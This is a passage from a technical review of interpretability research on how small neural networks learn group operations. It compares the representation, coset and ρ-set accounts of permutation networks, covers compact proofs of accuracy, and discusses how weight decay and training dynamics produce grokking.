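They compared its logits with the characters of each representation. The correlation was 0.767 for the standard representation, 0.509 for the sign representation and zero for the rest. The characters of different representations are uncorrelated, so the squares of these correlations add up to the 84.8% of the logits' variance mentioned earlier. The correlations also imply that the coefficient of the sign representation is about two thirds that of the standard representation, which is more than enough to bring the margin up to its limit.

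The same two representations account for the weights into the hidden layer. These weights could vary in 120 independent directions across the 120 permutations, but they vary in only 17, which correspond to the 16 entries of the standard matrices and the sign. For each of the two inputs, the standard entries explain 93.0% of the variance and the sign explains 6.95%. In the output weights, the shares are 84.5% and 9.58%, leaving about 6% unexplained.

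The neurons divide just as cleanly, with 119 for the standard representation, 7 for the sign representation, and 2 that never activate. He and colleagues later proved that, in a simplified version of training, neurons with squared activations each converge to a single irreducible representation for any finite group.

Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the product matrices ρ(ab) from the hidden activations. They projected the activations onto the space spanned by the entries of ρ(ab), then changed coordinates. For the standard representation, the result matched the true matrices with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. The projection makes a small error easier to achieve, because it leaves only combinations of the right entries. Still, the test shows that all 16 entries are present and can be separated, and it failed for the representations that the network had not learned.

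The ablations are better evidence that the network depends on these matrices. For comparison, giving all 120 answers equal probability produces a loss of 4.79.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Replace the neurons' product terms with exact matrix entries | 7.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Project the hidden layer onto the 17 directions | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Project it onto what is left of the output weights | 4.80 |
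| Remove the standard product matrix from the hidden layer | 7.55 |
| Remove the sign product from the hidden layer | 0.0009 |

Removing the sign does far less damage than removing the standard representation. This agrees with the table of characters, where removing the sign reduces the margin by a third but the right answer still scores highest.

### Seven groups

Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven groups. Two were cyclic, with 113 and 118 elements. Two consisted of the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon, one with 59 sides and the other with 61. The other three were all permutations of five objects, all permutations of six, and the 60 even permutations of five. For each group, they trained four networks with attention and four without, 56 in all. In the networks without attention, the key representations explained on average more than 99% of the variance of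 the input weights for every group.

The logits fit less well. Characters explained 93 to 99% of the variance in the cyclic groups, but only 25 to 85% in the 40 networks trained on the other five groups. Only one of those networks matched the main network's 84.8%, and the next best reached 73%, so the main network's result is unusually high. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the unexplained variance to by-products of the ReLU neurons, which can only approximate a matrix product and also produce other terms that the output weights fail to filter out. They don't count the poorer fit against their account.

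To test this, they kept only the product terms of the key representations in the hidden layer. For permutations of five and six objects, the average loss fell, which suggests that the remainder was indeed noise. For the cyclic groups, it rose, from 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.02 in the transformers trained on addition modulo 113. This conflicts with their statement that the restriction does no harm, and with the result of Nanda and colleagues, whose network improved when restricted in much the same way. The rise suggests that these networks also used something besides the retained terms. It doesn't undermine the Clock, since at a loss of 0.02 the right answer still usually has about 98% of the probability.

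Networks trained on the same group did not all learn the same representations. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on the group of permutations of five objects. Most used two representations, typically the sign and the standard one, but some used more, and none used the six-dimensional one. The researchers conclude that the networks all learn circuits from the same family, but which ones they learn varies between runs.

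The researchers were surprised that the networks learned the standard representation much more often than a second four-dimensional representation, obtained by multiplying the standard matrices by the sign. In the second representation, a candidate that differs from the correct answer by a swap scores −2 instead of 2. The best wrong score is then 1, so this representation has a margin of 3 on its own, against 2 for the standard one. The two have the same dimension, so a bias toward smaller matrices can't explain the result.

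### How do ReLU neurons multiply matrices?

The second step of the algorithm requires the hidden layer to multiply ρ(a) by ρ(b). For the sign representation, Chughtai and colleagues could read the method directly from the weights. Write s and t for the signs of the two inputs, each 1 or −1. Four neurons are enough:

ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s) = 2st

If the signs match, one of the first two terms is 2 and the rest are 0. If they differ, one of the last two is 2 and the total is −2. (The paper prints plus signs throughout, which would give 2 in every case. The minus signs come from the output weights.)

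A single neuron of this kind is only partly a multiplier, because

ReLU(s + t) = ½(1 + s + t + st)

The terms s, t and st contribute equally to its variance, with measured shares of 33.3% each. The s and t terms cancel only when the output weights combine several neurons.

The standard neurons carry even less of the product. On average, 39.6% of their variance came from the entries of ρ(a), 37.1% from those of ρ(b) and 11.3% from those of ρ(ab), while the remaining 12.1% fitted none of these. In the other groups, ρ(ab) accounted for about 8 to 17% on average. A small share doesn't by itself contradict the account, because removing the ρ(ab) part made the main network's loss much worse, while removing the ρ(a) and ρ(b) parts left it unchanged.

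It leaves open how 119 neurons produce the 16 entries of a matrix product. Chughtai and colleagues suggest a version of the four-neuron trick that works for entries of −1, 0 and 1, but it requires adding a constant inside each ReLU, and their hidden layer has no such constants. It would also need too many neurons. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the usual way takes 64 products, or 256 neurons at four per product. Even Strassen's method, a faster procedure they mention as a possibility, takes 49 products and therefore 196 neurons, so the network must use a method that needs fewer.

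Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) confirm in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that each neuron uses a single irreducible representation. Their main objection is that the earlier account treats the ReLU step as a black box and so doesn't fully explain the algorithm. Yip and colleagues made the same complaint about the Clock. The gap matters more for permutations, because the two rival readings of these networks differ from Chughtai and colleagues' account of what the neurons do in this step. One reading is based on cosets and the other on sets of vectors that the group permutes.

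## Permutations again: cosets, permuted vector sets and proofs of accuracy

If 119 neurons are too few to multiply 4 × 4 matrices in the usual way, the network may not be multiplying matrices at all. Stander and colleagues came to this view after training 128 networks of the same design on the 120 permutations of five objects. In their account, each neuron sorts the two inputs into a few large classes and checks whether the classes match.

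### Classes of permutations

The classes are cosets. The 24 permutations that keep 1 in first place form a subgroup. Multiplying each of them on the right by a fixed permutation g gives a right coset, whose rows all begin with the same number as g's row. There are five such cosets, one for each possible first number, and every permutation belongs to exactly one. Multiplying on the left gives left cosets. For the subgroup that keeps 5 in last place, each left coset consists of the permutations that have 5 in one particular place.

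Parity is the simplest case. The 60 even permutations form a subgroup, and its only other coset contains the 60 odd ones. The parities of two permutations determine the parity of their product, just as with sums of even and odd numbers. With s and t again standing for the signs of the two inputs, a parity neuron computes

ReLU(s − t)

which is 2 if the left input is even and the right one odd, and 0 otherwise. An output of 2 therefore means that the product is odd. An output of 0 is less informative, because the product is still odd in a third of those cases. A second neuron, ReLU(t − s), catches them. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two parity neurons. Chughtai and colleagues had described these neurons in much the same way, so the dispute is about all the others.

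### Testing for a 5 in first place

No other useful subgroup works as simply as parity, because the cosets of the two inputs usually don't determine the coset of the product. But a right coset of one subgroup can also be a left coset of another. For example, the permutations that have 5 in first place are a right coset of the subgroup that fixes 1 and a left coset of the subgroup that fixes 5. A neuron can test whether the product belongs to this shared coset.

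To find the first entry of the product ab, read the first number in a's row, then look in that place in b's row. If a begins with 2, for example, the product begins with whatever b has in second place. So the product begins with 5 exactly when the first number in a's row matches the place of the 5 in b's row. The neuron gives each possibility a value:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
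| Value if a's row begins with this number | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Value if b's row has its 5 in this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The neuron adds the two values and applies ReLU. For a = (2 1 3 4 5) and b = (1 5 3 4 2), the product is (5 1 3 4 2) and the values are 2 and −2, so the neuron outputs 0. If b is (1 2 3 5 4) instead, the product begins with 2 and b's value is 2, so the neuron outputs 4.

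The sum is 0 only when the two numbers match, but ReLU also turns negative sums into 0. If a still begins with 2 but b has its 5 in first place, b's value is −4 and the sum is −2, so the neuron outputs 0 even though the product doesn't begin with 5. Of the 25 equally common combinations, five give a sum of 0, ten a positive sum and ten a negative one. The product therefore never begins with 5 when the neuron fires, and does so in only a third of the cases where it outputs 0. A second neuron with all signs reversed fires on the ten negative sums, and the two outputs add up to the absolute value of the sum.

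When the neuron fires, its output weights lower the logits of the 24 answers that begin with 5, relative to the other 96. This is one of 25 tests, one for each number in each place. A test fires only if the product does not have that number in that place, so no test counts against the right answer. Every wrong answer differs from the right one in at least two places, so at least two tests count against it. Together, the tests single out one permutation without any matrix multiplication.

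### Coset measurements

Stander and colleagues discovered this pattern in a histogram. One neuron's preactivations took only a few distinct values, and these matched the cosets of a subgroup with 20 elements. To test all neurons for such patterns, they measured how much a function f on the group still varies inside the cosets of a subgroup H:

C = (sum of the variances of f within each coset of H) / (variance of f over the whole group)

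If f is constant on every coset, C is 0. For a function unrelated to a subgroup with five cosets, C would be about 5, so a value below 1 is already evidence that the function is related to the subgroup. For the neuron in the histogram, C was 2.96 after 100,000 training steps and below 0.00001 after 130,000.

They computed C for every neuron and each of the group's 156 subgroups, then repeated the search in 100 networks trained on permutations of six objects. More than 99.2% of the neurons had a subgroup with C below 1, and for most of them C was below one millionth. Many networks mixed several kinds of subgroup, but all had at least a few neurons for the subgroups that fix one object.

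In the ablation mentioned earlier, which hardly affected accuracy, Stander and colleagues deleted only the neurons with C of at least 1. Lowering the threshold to 10⁻⁷ removed 42 of the 128 neurons in the median network, and the median accuracy was still 100%, although accuracy collapsed in many other networks. The neurons that fit the cosets most closely therefore account for most of the accuracy.

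Neurons that test for the same coset also had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81. Between neurons that test for different cosets of related subgroups, such as those fixing 1 and those fixing 2, the correlation was −0.002. These neurons often use the same representation, so two neurons can share a representation and still behave differently.

### Interventions that addition networks also pass

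Stander and colleagues then altered the networks in ways whose effects their account predicts. Wu and colleagues later made the same changes to 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups that a coset circuit could use and has only the approximate cosets described earlier.

| Change | Permutations: accuracy | Permutations: loss | Addition: accuracy | Addition: loss |
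|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of both embeddings | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Reverse the sign of the left embedding | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.8% | 1.79 |
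| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.2% | 0.78 |

The coset account predicts each of these results. The left embedding stores right cosets and the right embedding stores left cosets, so swapping them should ruin the test. Reversing both signs only exchanges positive and negative sums, while reversing one stops matching values from cancelling. The absolute value should help because a single neuron can then detect a mismatch in either direction. Stander and colleagues considered this improvement a strange property that matrix multiplication does not predict.

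But the addition networks, which can't be using cosets, respond to every change in the same direction. The interventions are therefore weak evidence for the coset account, though a different outcome would have been strong evidence against it. Swapping the embeddings is the least informative intervention. Any correct network for permutations should fail this test because the order of the inputs matters, and the addition networks fail it because they learned different weights for the two inputs.

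Wu and colleagues also explain the effect of the absolute value more simply. As in addition networks, the x/2 parts of ReLU cancel when the network adds up its neurons, which leaves |x|/2. Replacing ReLU with |x| therefore roughly doubles every logit, and doubling the margins approximately squares the small probability of a wrong answer. The square of 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ is 3.9 × 10⁻¹². If the original probability were split equally among ten wrong answers, the new loss would be a tenth of this, or 3.9 × 10⁻¹³, close to the measured 3.69 × 10⁻¹³.

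### Why the evidence fits both accounts

The product ab and a candidate c share the coset for "5 in first place" if both rows begin with 5, and likewise for the other numbers and places. The number of the 25 cosets that contain both permutations is therefore the number of places in which their rows agree. This equals the number of fixed points of abc⁻¹, and the standard character is one less. Networks that count shared cosets would therefore rank all 120 answers in the same order as networks that compute characters.

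The overlap extends to the hidden layer. Each of the 25 entries in the permutation matrix for ab is 1 if a given number is in a given place and 0 otherwise, so the entries are the answers to the 25 coset tests. Chughtai and colleagues showed that the matrix for ab can be read from the hidden activations and that the network fails without it. Both results are what we would expect if the neurons test for cosets.

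The two accounts differ over how the hidden layer computes these entries. When two permutation matrices are multiplied, each entry is a sum of five products, one for each number that could link the two rows. A coset neuron instead compares two labels by subtraction. Stander and colleagues looked for matrix multiplication and found it only for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. They also point out that the group has far more subgroups than irreducible representations, so the two descriptions can't be equivalent. For example, neurons for one ten-element subgroup used one of two representations, depending on the run, but behaved the same way with either.

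The coset account also leaves some facts unexplained. A function that is 1 on a coset and 0 elsewhere always contains a constant part, which belongs to the trivial representation, and for most subgroups it also contains parts from several other representations. But each neuron in the networks uses a single representation and has no constant part. The five values in the table above also add up to 0, which the coset account doesn't require. Stander and colleagues say they can't explain why each circuit concentrates on one representation.

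### Vectors that the group permutes

Wu and colleagues reconciled the two accounts by looking more closely at which combinations of matrix entries the neurons use. Every matrix in a representation rearranges the vectors in some small sets, sending each vector to a member of the same set. Wu and colleagues call such a set a ρ-set, after the usual symbol for a representation.

For the standard representation of the permutations of five objects, the smallest useful ρ-set has five vectors. Subtracting the average from each entry of (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the four similar lists gives these vectors, the first being (0.8, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2). They are five evenly spaced corners in a four-dimensional space. With four objects, the corners form a tetrahedron, which Wu and colleagues recovered directly from the weights of a trained network.

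In a ρ-set circuit, each neuron has two vectors u and u′ from the set, and all neurons share one more vector v. Up to scaling, the weights are

left input: u · ρ(a)v

right input: −v · ρ(b)u′

output for the answer c: −u · ρ(c)u′

Each of the 25 pairs (u, u′) has one neuron, or several neurons that together replace one. The vector v determines the five input values. Its dot products with the five corners could be 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, in which case the neuron for "5 in first place" is one of the 25.

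The same weights therefore fit both earlier descriptions. They use the entries of a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found. They are also constant on cosets, because all permutations that send a corner to the same place get the same value. Wu and colleagues proved the converse, that any function with both properties comes from a ρ-set in this way. For a single set of weights, their description is thus equivalent to combining the earlier two. They added the relation between the input and output weights and the relation between different neurons.

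This also explains why networks learn the standard representation much more often than its product with the sign. A complete circuit for the standard representation needs 25 neurons because its smallest ρ-set has five vectors, while a circuit for the product needs 100 because its smallest ρ-set has ten. None of Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the six-dimensional representation. Its smallest ρ-set has 20 vectors, so a complete circuit would need 400 neurons, and these networks have 128.

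Two papers from 2026 bear on this account. For squared activations and training on the whole table, He and colleagues proved that each neuron's weights reduce to vector products of this kind and that the output weights align with the input weights. They also proved that the neurons together produce the right answer, but only for groups in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter, which excludes permutations. They present the pattern in the weights as new, but Wu and colleagues had already observed it in trained networks.

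In the other paper, *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) trained 20 more networks on the permutations of five objects. By their theory, the standard representation and its product with the sign are equally good, yet all 20 networks learned the representation used by the coset circuit. They don't know why, but the difference between 25 and 100 neurons is a plausible reason. They also restricted the embeddings of some networks to functions based on cosets. Networks restricted to part of a representation never generalized, while those with the full coset construction learned as quickly as networks given the whole representation. This fits the idea that cosets and representations describe the same circuit, as long as the set of cosets is complete.

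### Every input is a copy of one input

The whole circuit adds up 25 neurons. Because ρ(a) and ρ(b) only rearrange the set, the sum over all pairs (u, u′) stays the same if one relabels the vectors to absorb a and b. The inputs then disappear from inside ReLU and reappear next to c:

logit(c) = −Σ (u · ρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)u′) · ReLU(v · (u − u′))

The sum runs over all pairs of vectors in the set. The logit depends on the inputs a and b and the candidate c only through the permutation a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which represents how c differs from the correct product and is the identity exactly when c = ab.

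For the standard representation, the formula becomes much simpler. Write π for a⁻¹cb⁻¹ and v₁ to v₅ for the five input values. Apart from a constant,

logit(c) = −½ Σₘ |vₘ − v_π(m)|

where m runs from 1 to 5. If π is the identity, every term is 0. If the five values are all different, any other π gives a negative number, so the right answer wins.

With the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, a candidate for which π swaps 1 and 2 scores −2, and one for which π swaps 1 and 5 scores −8, although both have three fixed points. Rotating 1, 2 and 3 leaves only two fixed points but scores −4, which is higher than the second swap's score. Ranking candidates by fixed points therefore only approximates what a ρ-set circuit computes. With these five values, the number of fixed points would explain about 53% of the variance of the circuit's logits. That may be one reason characters fitted the logits of many permutation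 networks so poorly, although Chughtai and colleagues' main network fitted better than this.

Under the general formula, multiplying a on the left by g and b on the right by h moves the logit for c to gch. Wu and colleagues call this symmetry bi-equivariance. For an ideal circuit, the 14,400 products are therefore relabelled copies of a single case, and one run with the identity as both inputs is enough to check them all. If the identity has the largest of the 120 logits in that run, the network is right on every pair, with the same margin each time.

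### Turning an explanation into a proof

A real network only approximates the ideal circuit. To check whether the approximation is good enough, Wu and colleagues used compact proofs, a method that Jason Gross and others had introduced in 2024 for networks that find the largest of four numbers. The method uses a program that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is wrong, so a bad explanation can only lower the bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the method rewards both accuracy and simplicity, since a good explanation should give a high bound with little computation.

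Two programs show the extremes. One always returns 0, which is a valid but useless ("vacuous") bound for any network. The other runs the network on all 14,400 pairs and returns the exact accuracy, without using any explanation.

The program for ρ-sets works between these extremes. It first checks that the proposed vectors form a ρ-set and that the neurons share one v. It then builds the idealized network and finds its margin from a single forward pass. Next, for each pair of inputs, it uses the sizes of the differences between the two networks' weights to calculate how far the real logits could differ from the ideal ones. If the margin exceeds this limit, the right answer must have the highest logit, and the pair counts as proved correct. The lower bound on accuracy is the share of pairs proved correct.

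Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 newly trained networks for the permutations of five objects. For 45 of the networks, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on every pair. These times don't include the search for the explanation, which was the most fragile step. They ran the search several times for each network and kept the explanation with the best bound, which is legitimate because every bound is valid.

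The saving is modest for a group of this size but grows with the group. For n elements and m neurons, the number of steps is proportional to mn³ for brute force and mn² for the ρ-set program.

They also wrote a program based on cosets, and it returned 0% for every network. The coset account doesn't include the values the neurons should give to different cosets or the size of the output weights, so the program has to use the worst case for both. In the network they show in detail, the idealized coset circuit has a positive margin, but the real logits could deviate by far more than that margin. This shows that the coset account was incomplete as it stood, but doesn't refute it. Translating an informal explanation into a program involves choices, and Wu and colleagues concede that some of theirs may have been too pessimistic.

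### The networks that do not fit

On closer inspection, 45 of the 100 networks deviated from the ρ-set account, and the program could guarantee almost nothing about their accuracy. The average bound for the other 55 was 91.7%. Forty-five of these had bounds of at least 95%, so the remaining ten must have averaged between about 54% and 77%.

Some of the 45 networks do not use the same v in all neurons of a circuit, so the relabelling that removes a and b from inside ReLU does not work for them. These networks tend to have a higher loss and larger weights, and Wu and colleagues suspect that training settled on a worse solution. The different versions of v still all lie in one plane, which suggests some structure that nobody has explained. Other networks lack neurons for some of the 25 pairs. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms, much as addition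 networks approximate an integral.

Individual neurons in all 100 networks still used a single representation and were constant on cosets. Both earlier accounts therefore describe the neurons correctly, even in networks where nobody knows how the neurons combine. Wu and colleagues discovered the deviations only by investigating why some proofs gave such low bounds.

The evidence is strong for the networks that do fit the account. Replacing all their weights with the idealized ones lowered the loss in every case, so whatever the account leaves out doesn't help reduce the loss. But the guarantee covers only accuracy. Wu and colleagues got no meaningful bounds when they adapted the method to the loss.

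The account also covers fewer networks in other groups. For the permutations of four objects, 48% of networks deviated from it, and for the even permutations of five, 78% did. Missing pairs were more common in groups whose smallest ρ-sets are large relative to the group.

Each of these proofs also required a person to work out the circuit first. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to using compact proofs on larger models, because people have had to construct a proof by hand for each model and task. It outlines how one could instead derive a proof from a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the first one's activations as sums of simpler features. In principle, the same procedure could then apply to any model with a trained crosscoder.

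## How training produces the circuits

Training a network is a different computation from running it. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure, gradient descent, is a search over possible values of the weights, and the finished circuits are the result of that search. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113 has more than 200,000 weights.

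A network could also fit its 3,830 training pairs by memorizing them. At first, this one did.

### Three phases in the mod-113 network

Accuracy on held-out pairs barely changes during the long delay before grokking, so it provides little information about that period. Nanda and colleagues therefore used what they knew about the finished circuit to define two other measures, which they computed throughout training.

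The restricted loss is the loss after removing everything from the logits except a constant and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies. It is low if the circuit can do the sums by itself. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. It is low if the network can fit those pairs without the circuit. A memorizing network can, because memorized answers are spread over many frequencies and losing five of them does little damage.

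| Phase | Steps | Training loss | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | stays low | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | stays low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

In the middle phase, the network still fits its training pairs but relies more and more on the key frequencies. The held-out loss stays high because the remaining memorizing weights add wrong contributions to the logits. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies, accuracy improved well before the intact network generalized. Held-out accuracy jumps suddenly in the cleanup phase, when the memorizing weights shrink and no longer outweigh a circuit that already works.

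Four more runs went through the same phases. All finished memorizing at around step 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. The measures can't predict those times, and they require the key frequencies, which come from the finished network. One can avoid this requirement by computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest value, which gave similar curves.

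He et al. describe a slightly different sequence in a ReLU network trained on 75% of the table for addition modulo 23. By about step 1,000, the network had learned the training pairs whose mirror images were also in the training set, while its accuracy on the other training pairs had dropped to zero. It then memorized those other pairs. By step 2,200, most neurons already had a dominant frequency, mixed with weaker ones. The held-out loss then fell sharply while the weights were still growing. In the mod-113 network, by contrast, the total size of the weights fell throughout circuit formation and cleanup. The larger share of training pairs may explain the difference, but nobody has tested this.

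### What weight decay does

Memorizing more pairs takes more weight, but the Clock needs the same weights regardless of the training set's size. Weight decay should therefore favor the Clock once the training loss is close to zero. Nanda and colleagues consider this explanation likely but unproven. Their run without weight decay did not grok, and its excluded loss never rose, so the circuit apparently did not form. Dropout at moderate rates could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute values of the weights could not.

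Experiments with other moduli gave mixed support to the idea that weight decay penalizes memorization more as the training set grows. Networks trained on 30% of the table for modulus 53, only about 840 pairs, never generalized at the usual weight decay but did when it was five times as strong. Networks trained on 30% of the table for modulus 401, about 48,000 pairs, generalized immediately at every strength tried. Both results fit this idea, but networks trained on 10% of the table for modulus 401 never generalized, even though they had four times as many pairs as the mod-113 network. The share of the table therefore matters as well as the number of pairs.

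*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) measured how often very small networks grokked addition modulo 10 when trained on 80 of the 100 pairs. The share was 20% without weight decay, 27% at a strength of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and 0% at 1. In this setting, weight decay wasn't necessary for grokking but made it much more likely, and too much prevented learning. The percentages are rough because the held-out set has only 20 pairs and the paper gives ten runs per setting, which can't produce 27%.

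A simpler model helps to explain the delay. Some changes to the weights leave every training prediction the same. Along those directions, the training loss exerts no pull, and only weight decay moves the weights. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solved this case exactly for linear models. When weight decay is weak, the delay is proportional to

(1 − β) / (ηλ)

where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay and β is the momentum, the fraction of the previous update that carries over into the next. Doubling the weight decay should therefore halve the delay. Kim also found this scaling in a network trained on modular addition.

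Manir and Rupa found that five networks grokked when their typical weight had shrunk to about the same size, 0.022. Networks with GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, reached that size 6.9 times as fast and grokked correspondingly sooner. But total weight size can't be the whole explanation, because the weights in He and colleagues' network were still growing when its held-out loss fell. In their account, weight decay removes the weaker frequencies from each neuron while the dominant one keeps growing.

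### Why the weights become waves

Weight decay favors small weights, but that alone doesn't explain why the weights are waves. If a network gets every pair right, scaling up its weights lowers its loss further. Two such networks should therefore be compared by the margin each has on its worst pair, with the total size of the weights held fixed. By a known theorem, as weight decay becomes very weak, the weights that minimize the penalized loss approach the largest margin possible for their size.

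Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, proved which weights have the maximum margin in networks with one hidden layer, squared activations and at least 4(p − 1) neurons, trained on the whole table for a prime p. In every such network with the maximum margin, each neuron's weights for a, for b and for the answers are cosines at a single frequency, and the output phase is the sum of the two input phases. Every frequency appears in at least one neuron.

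The central step is a formula for how much one neuron contributes to the gap between the right answer's logit and the average wrong one. Write û(j), v̂(j) and ŵ(j) for the strength and phase of frequency j in the neuron's weights for a, for b and for the answers. Averaged over all pairs, the contribution is

2/((p − 1)p²) · Σⱼ û(j) · v̂(j) · ŵ(−j)

where the sum leaves out the constant part, j = 0. No term mixes two frequencies, because such mixtures average to zero over the full table. Each term is a product of three strengths, and this is why concentrating on one frequency pays off. Suppose that a neuron splits its weights equally between two frequencies without changing their total squared size. Each strength falls by a factor of √2, so each product falls by a factor of 2√2, and the two products together give only 71% of the original contribution. Splitting the weights among all 56 frequencies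 for modulus 113 would leave 13%.

Each neuron has a single frequency, but the network must use every frequency to reach the maximum margin. Together, the frequencies keep the scores of all wrong answers equally low, as in the earlier example modulo 7. Morwani and colleagues also constructed weights that get the whole table right without each neuron concentrating on a single frequency, but with a smaller margin.

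In experiments with modulus 71, squared-activation networks came close to the predicted margin, and each neuron had nearly all of its input-weight strength at one frequency. In ReLU networks trained with an ordinary penalty, that share was typically about 90%. The theorem assumes a penalty based on the cubes of the neurons' sizes instead of the squares, so it does not strictly apply to ordinary weight decay.

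Margin maximization also predicts too many frequencies for the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, which uses only five of the 56 possible frequencies. The version for other groups has the same problem. For permutations of five objects, it predicts that a network with at least 1,190 neurons will use every irreducible representation except the trivial one. Chughtai and colleagues' networks had 128 neurons and mostly used two representations. Margin maximization therefore explains well why each neuron specializes, but it is a poor guide to how many frequencies or representations a network uses.

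### How one frequency takes over a neuron

The margin theorem describes the best possible weights but not how training reaches them. He and colleagues studied the path. A neuron with random initial weights contains every frequency weakly. For one frequency in one neuron, let α be its strength in the input weights and β its strength in the output weights. Let D be the misalignment, the difference between the output phase and twice the input phase. With squared activations, the full table and small weights, training changes these quantities at the rates

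dα/dt ≈ 2p · αβ · cos D

dβ/dt ≈ p · α² · cos D

dD/dt ≈ −p · (4β + α²/β) · sin D

The paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its own later results require a plus. The third equation drives the misalignment towards 0, which produces the doubled phase found in trained networks. Under the first two equations, a frequency grows faster when it is already stronger and better aligned.

Small initial differences therefore become large. If two frequencies are perfectly aligned and each has α equal to √2 times β, a ratio that the equations preserve, then each β grows at a rate proportional to its own square. If one frequency starts 10% stronger, it grows a hundredfold while the other grows tenfold. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, because the random initial weights decide which frequency will dominate. They proved that if all frequencies start with equal strength,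 the one with the smallest misalignment very probably comes to dominate.

While the weights are small, the loss is approximately a constant minus the average gap between the right answer's logit and the others. Early training therefore increases the same average that Morwani and colleagues used to prove the margin theorem.

The mechanism also explains why different runs end up with different frequencies, but it treats each neuron separately. In He and colleagues' network, different frequencies come to dominate different neurons, and all 11 remain. In a transformer, the neurons share one learned embedding, so their frequencies may not develop independently, and the proof does not cover this case. *Alternating Gradient Flows*, a 2025 theory of feature learning, describes how neurons interact in another simplified network with squared activations. It predicts that training pauses repeatedly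 near points where the loss is almost flat, and that one new frequency emerges at each.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that theories of this kind write the weights as waves from the start and so assume that waves are relevant to addition. The objection is partly right, since a complete explanation would derive the waves from the training data alone. But writing the weights as waves does not force a neuron to keep only one of them, so the theories derive that outcome rather than assume it.

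### Is the circuit there before accuracy jumps?

Swaroop tested how much of the algorithm exists when a network has just memorized its training data. The experiment used addition modulo 97, networks with 256 ReLU neurons, 30% of the table for training and 15 random starting points. For some networks, a share of the training pairs had random wrong answers (label noise).

Swaroop saved each network when it first reached 99% accuracy on its training pairs and again at the end of training. From each neuron, he took only the dominant frequency and the three phases of its weights. He then built a new network from perfect waves with these frequencies and phases, using square waves for the inputs and cosines for the outputs, and tested both networks on the held-out pairs:

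| Wrong training answers | Network at memorization | Rebuilt from it | Network at the end | Rebuilt from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.2% | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 84.0% | 55.2% | 99.5% |
| 20% | 0.04% | 78.0% | 5.2% | 98.5% |
| 30% | 0.10% | 67.6% | 0.40% | 95.8% |

The same procedure applied to random weights gave chance accuracy, about 1%, so the rebuilding doesn't create the result by itself, though it helps a great deal. In Gromov's recipe, random input phases are enough if each output phase is their sum, so the trained networks mainly supply this relation between phases, in enough of their neurons. When Swaroop also copied the learned strengths and constants, the networks rebuilt from the memorization stage reached only 37 to 63% accuracy.

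Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. A more cautious reading is that the frequencies and phases are largely in place at memorization, but the weights are not yet the right sizes for the network to use them for addition. This reading is also consistent with the high restricted loss that Nanda and colleagues measured during memorization, because that loss depends on the sizes of the weights. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports a similar pattern under much heavier noise. When about 80% of the labels were wrong, networks still recovered the arithmetic rule internally, but fitting the wrong labels suppressed it in their answers.

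### Changing the learning rule

The path through the possible weights also depends on the learning rule, which is the method for computing each weight's training signal together with the method for turning signals into updates. Sager and colleagues compared many learning rules on addition modulo 31, using networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons. To measure how many neurons a circuit uses, they took the total size aⱼ of each neuron's outgoing weights and calculated

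effective number of neurons = (Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ²

This equals 256 if all neurons in a layer have outgoing weights of the same size and 1 if only one neuron has any.

With Adam, a standard optimizer, the first layer had about 154 effective neurons. Rescaling the training signals so that every neuron's signal had the same size but kept its direction raised that number to about 254 and lowered accuracy on held-out pairs from 99.8% to 97.6%. Both networks used the same wave-based algorithm. In the Adam network, nearly all neurons were still in use when it first fitted the training pairs, and the circuit shrank during the delay before grokking. Switching to equal signals after grokking spread the circuit across more neurons again within a few hundred passes through the data.

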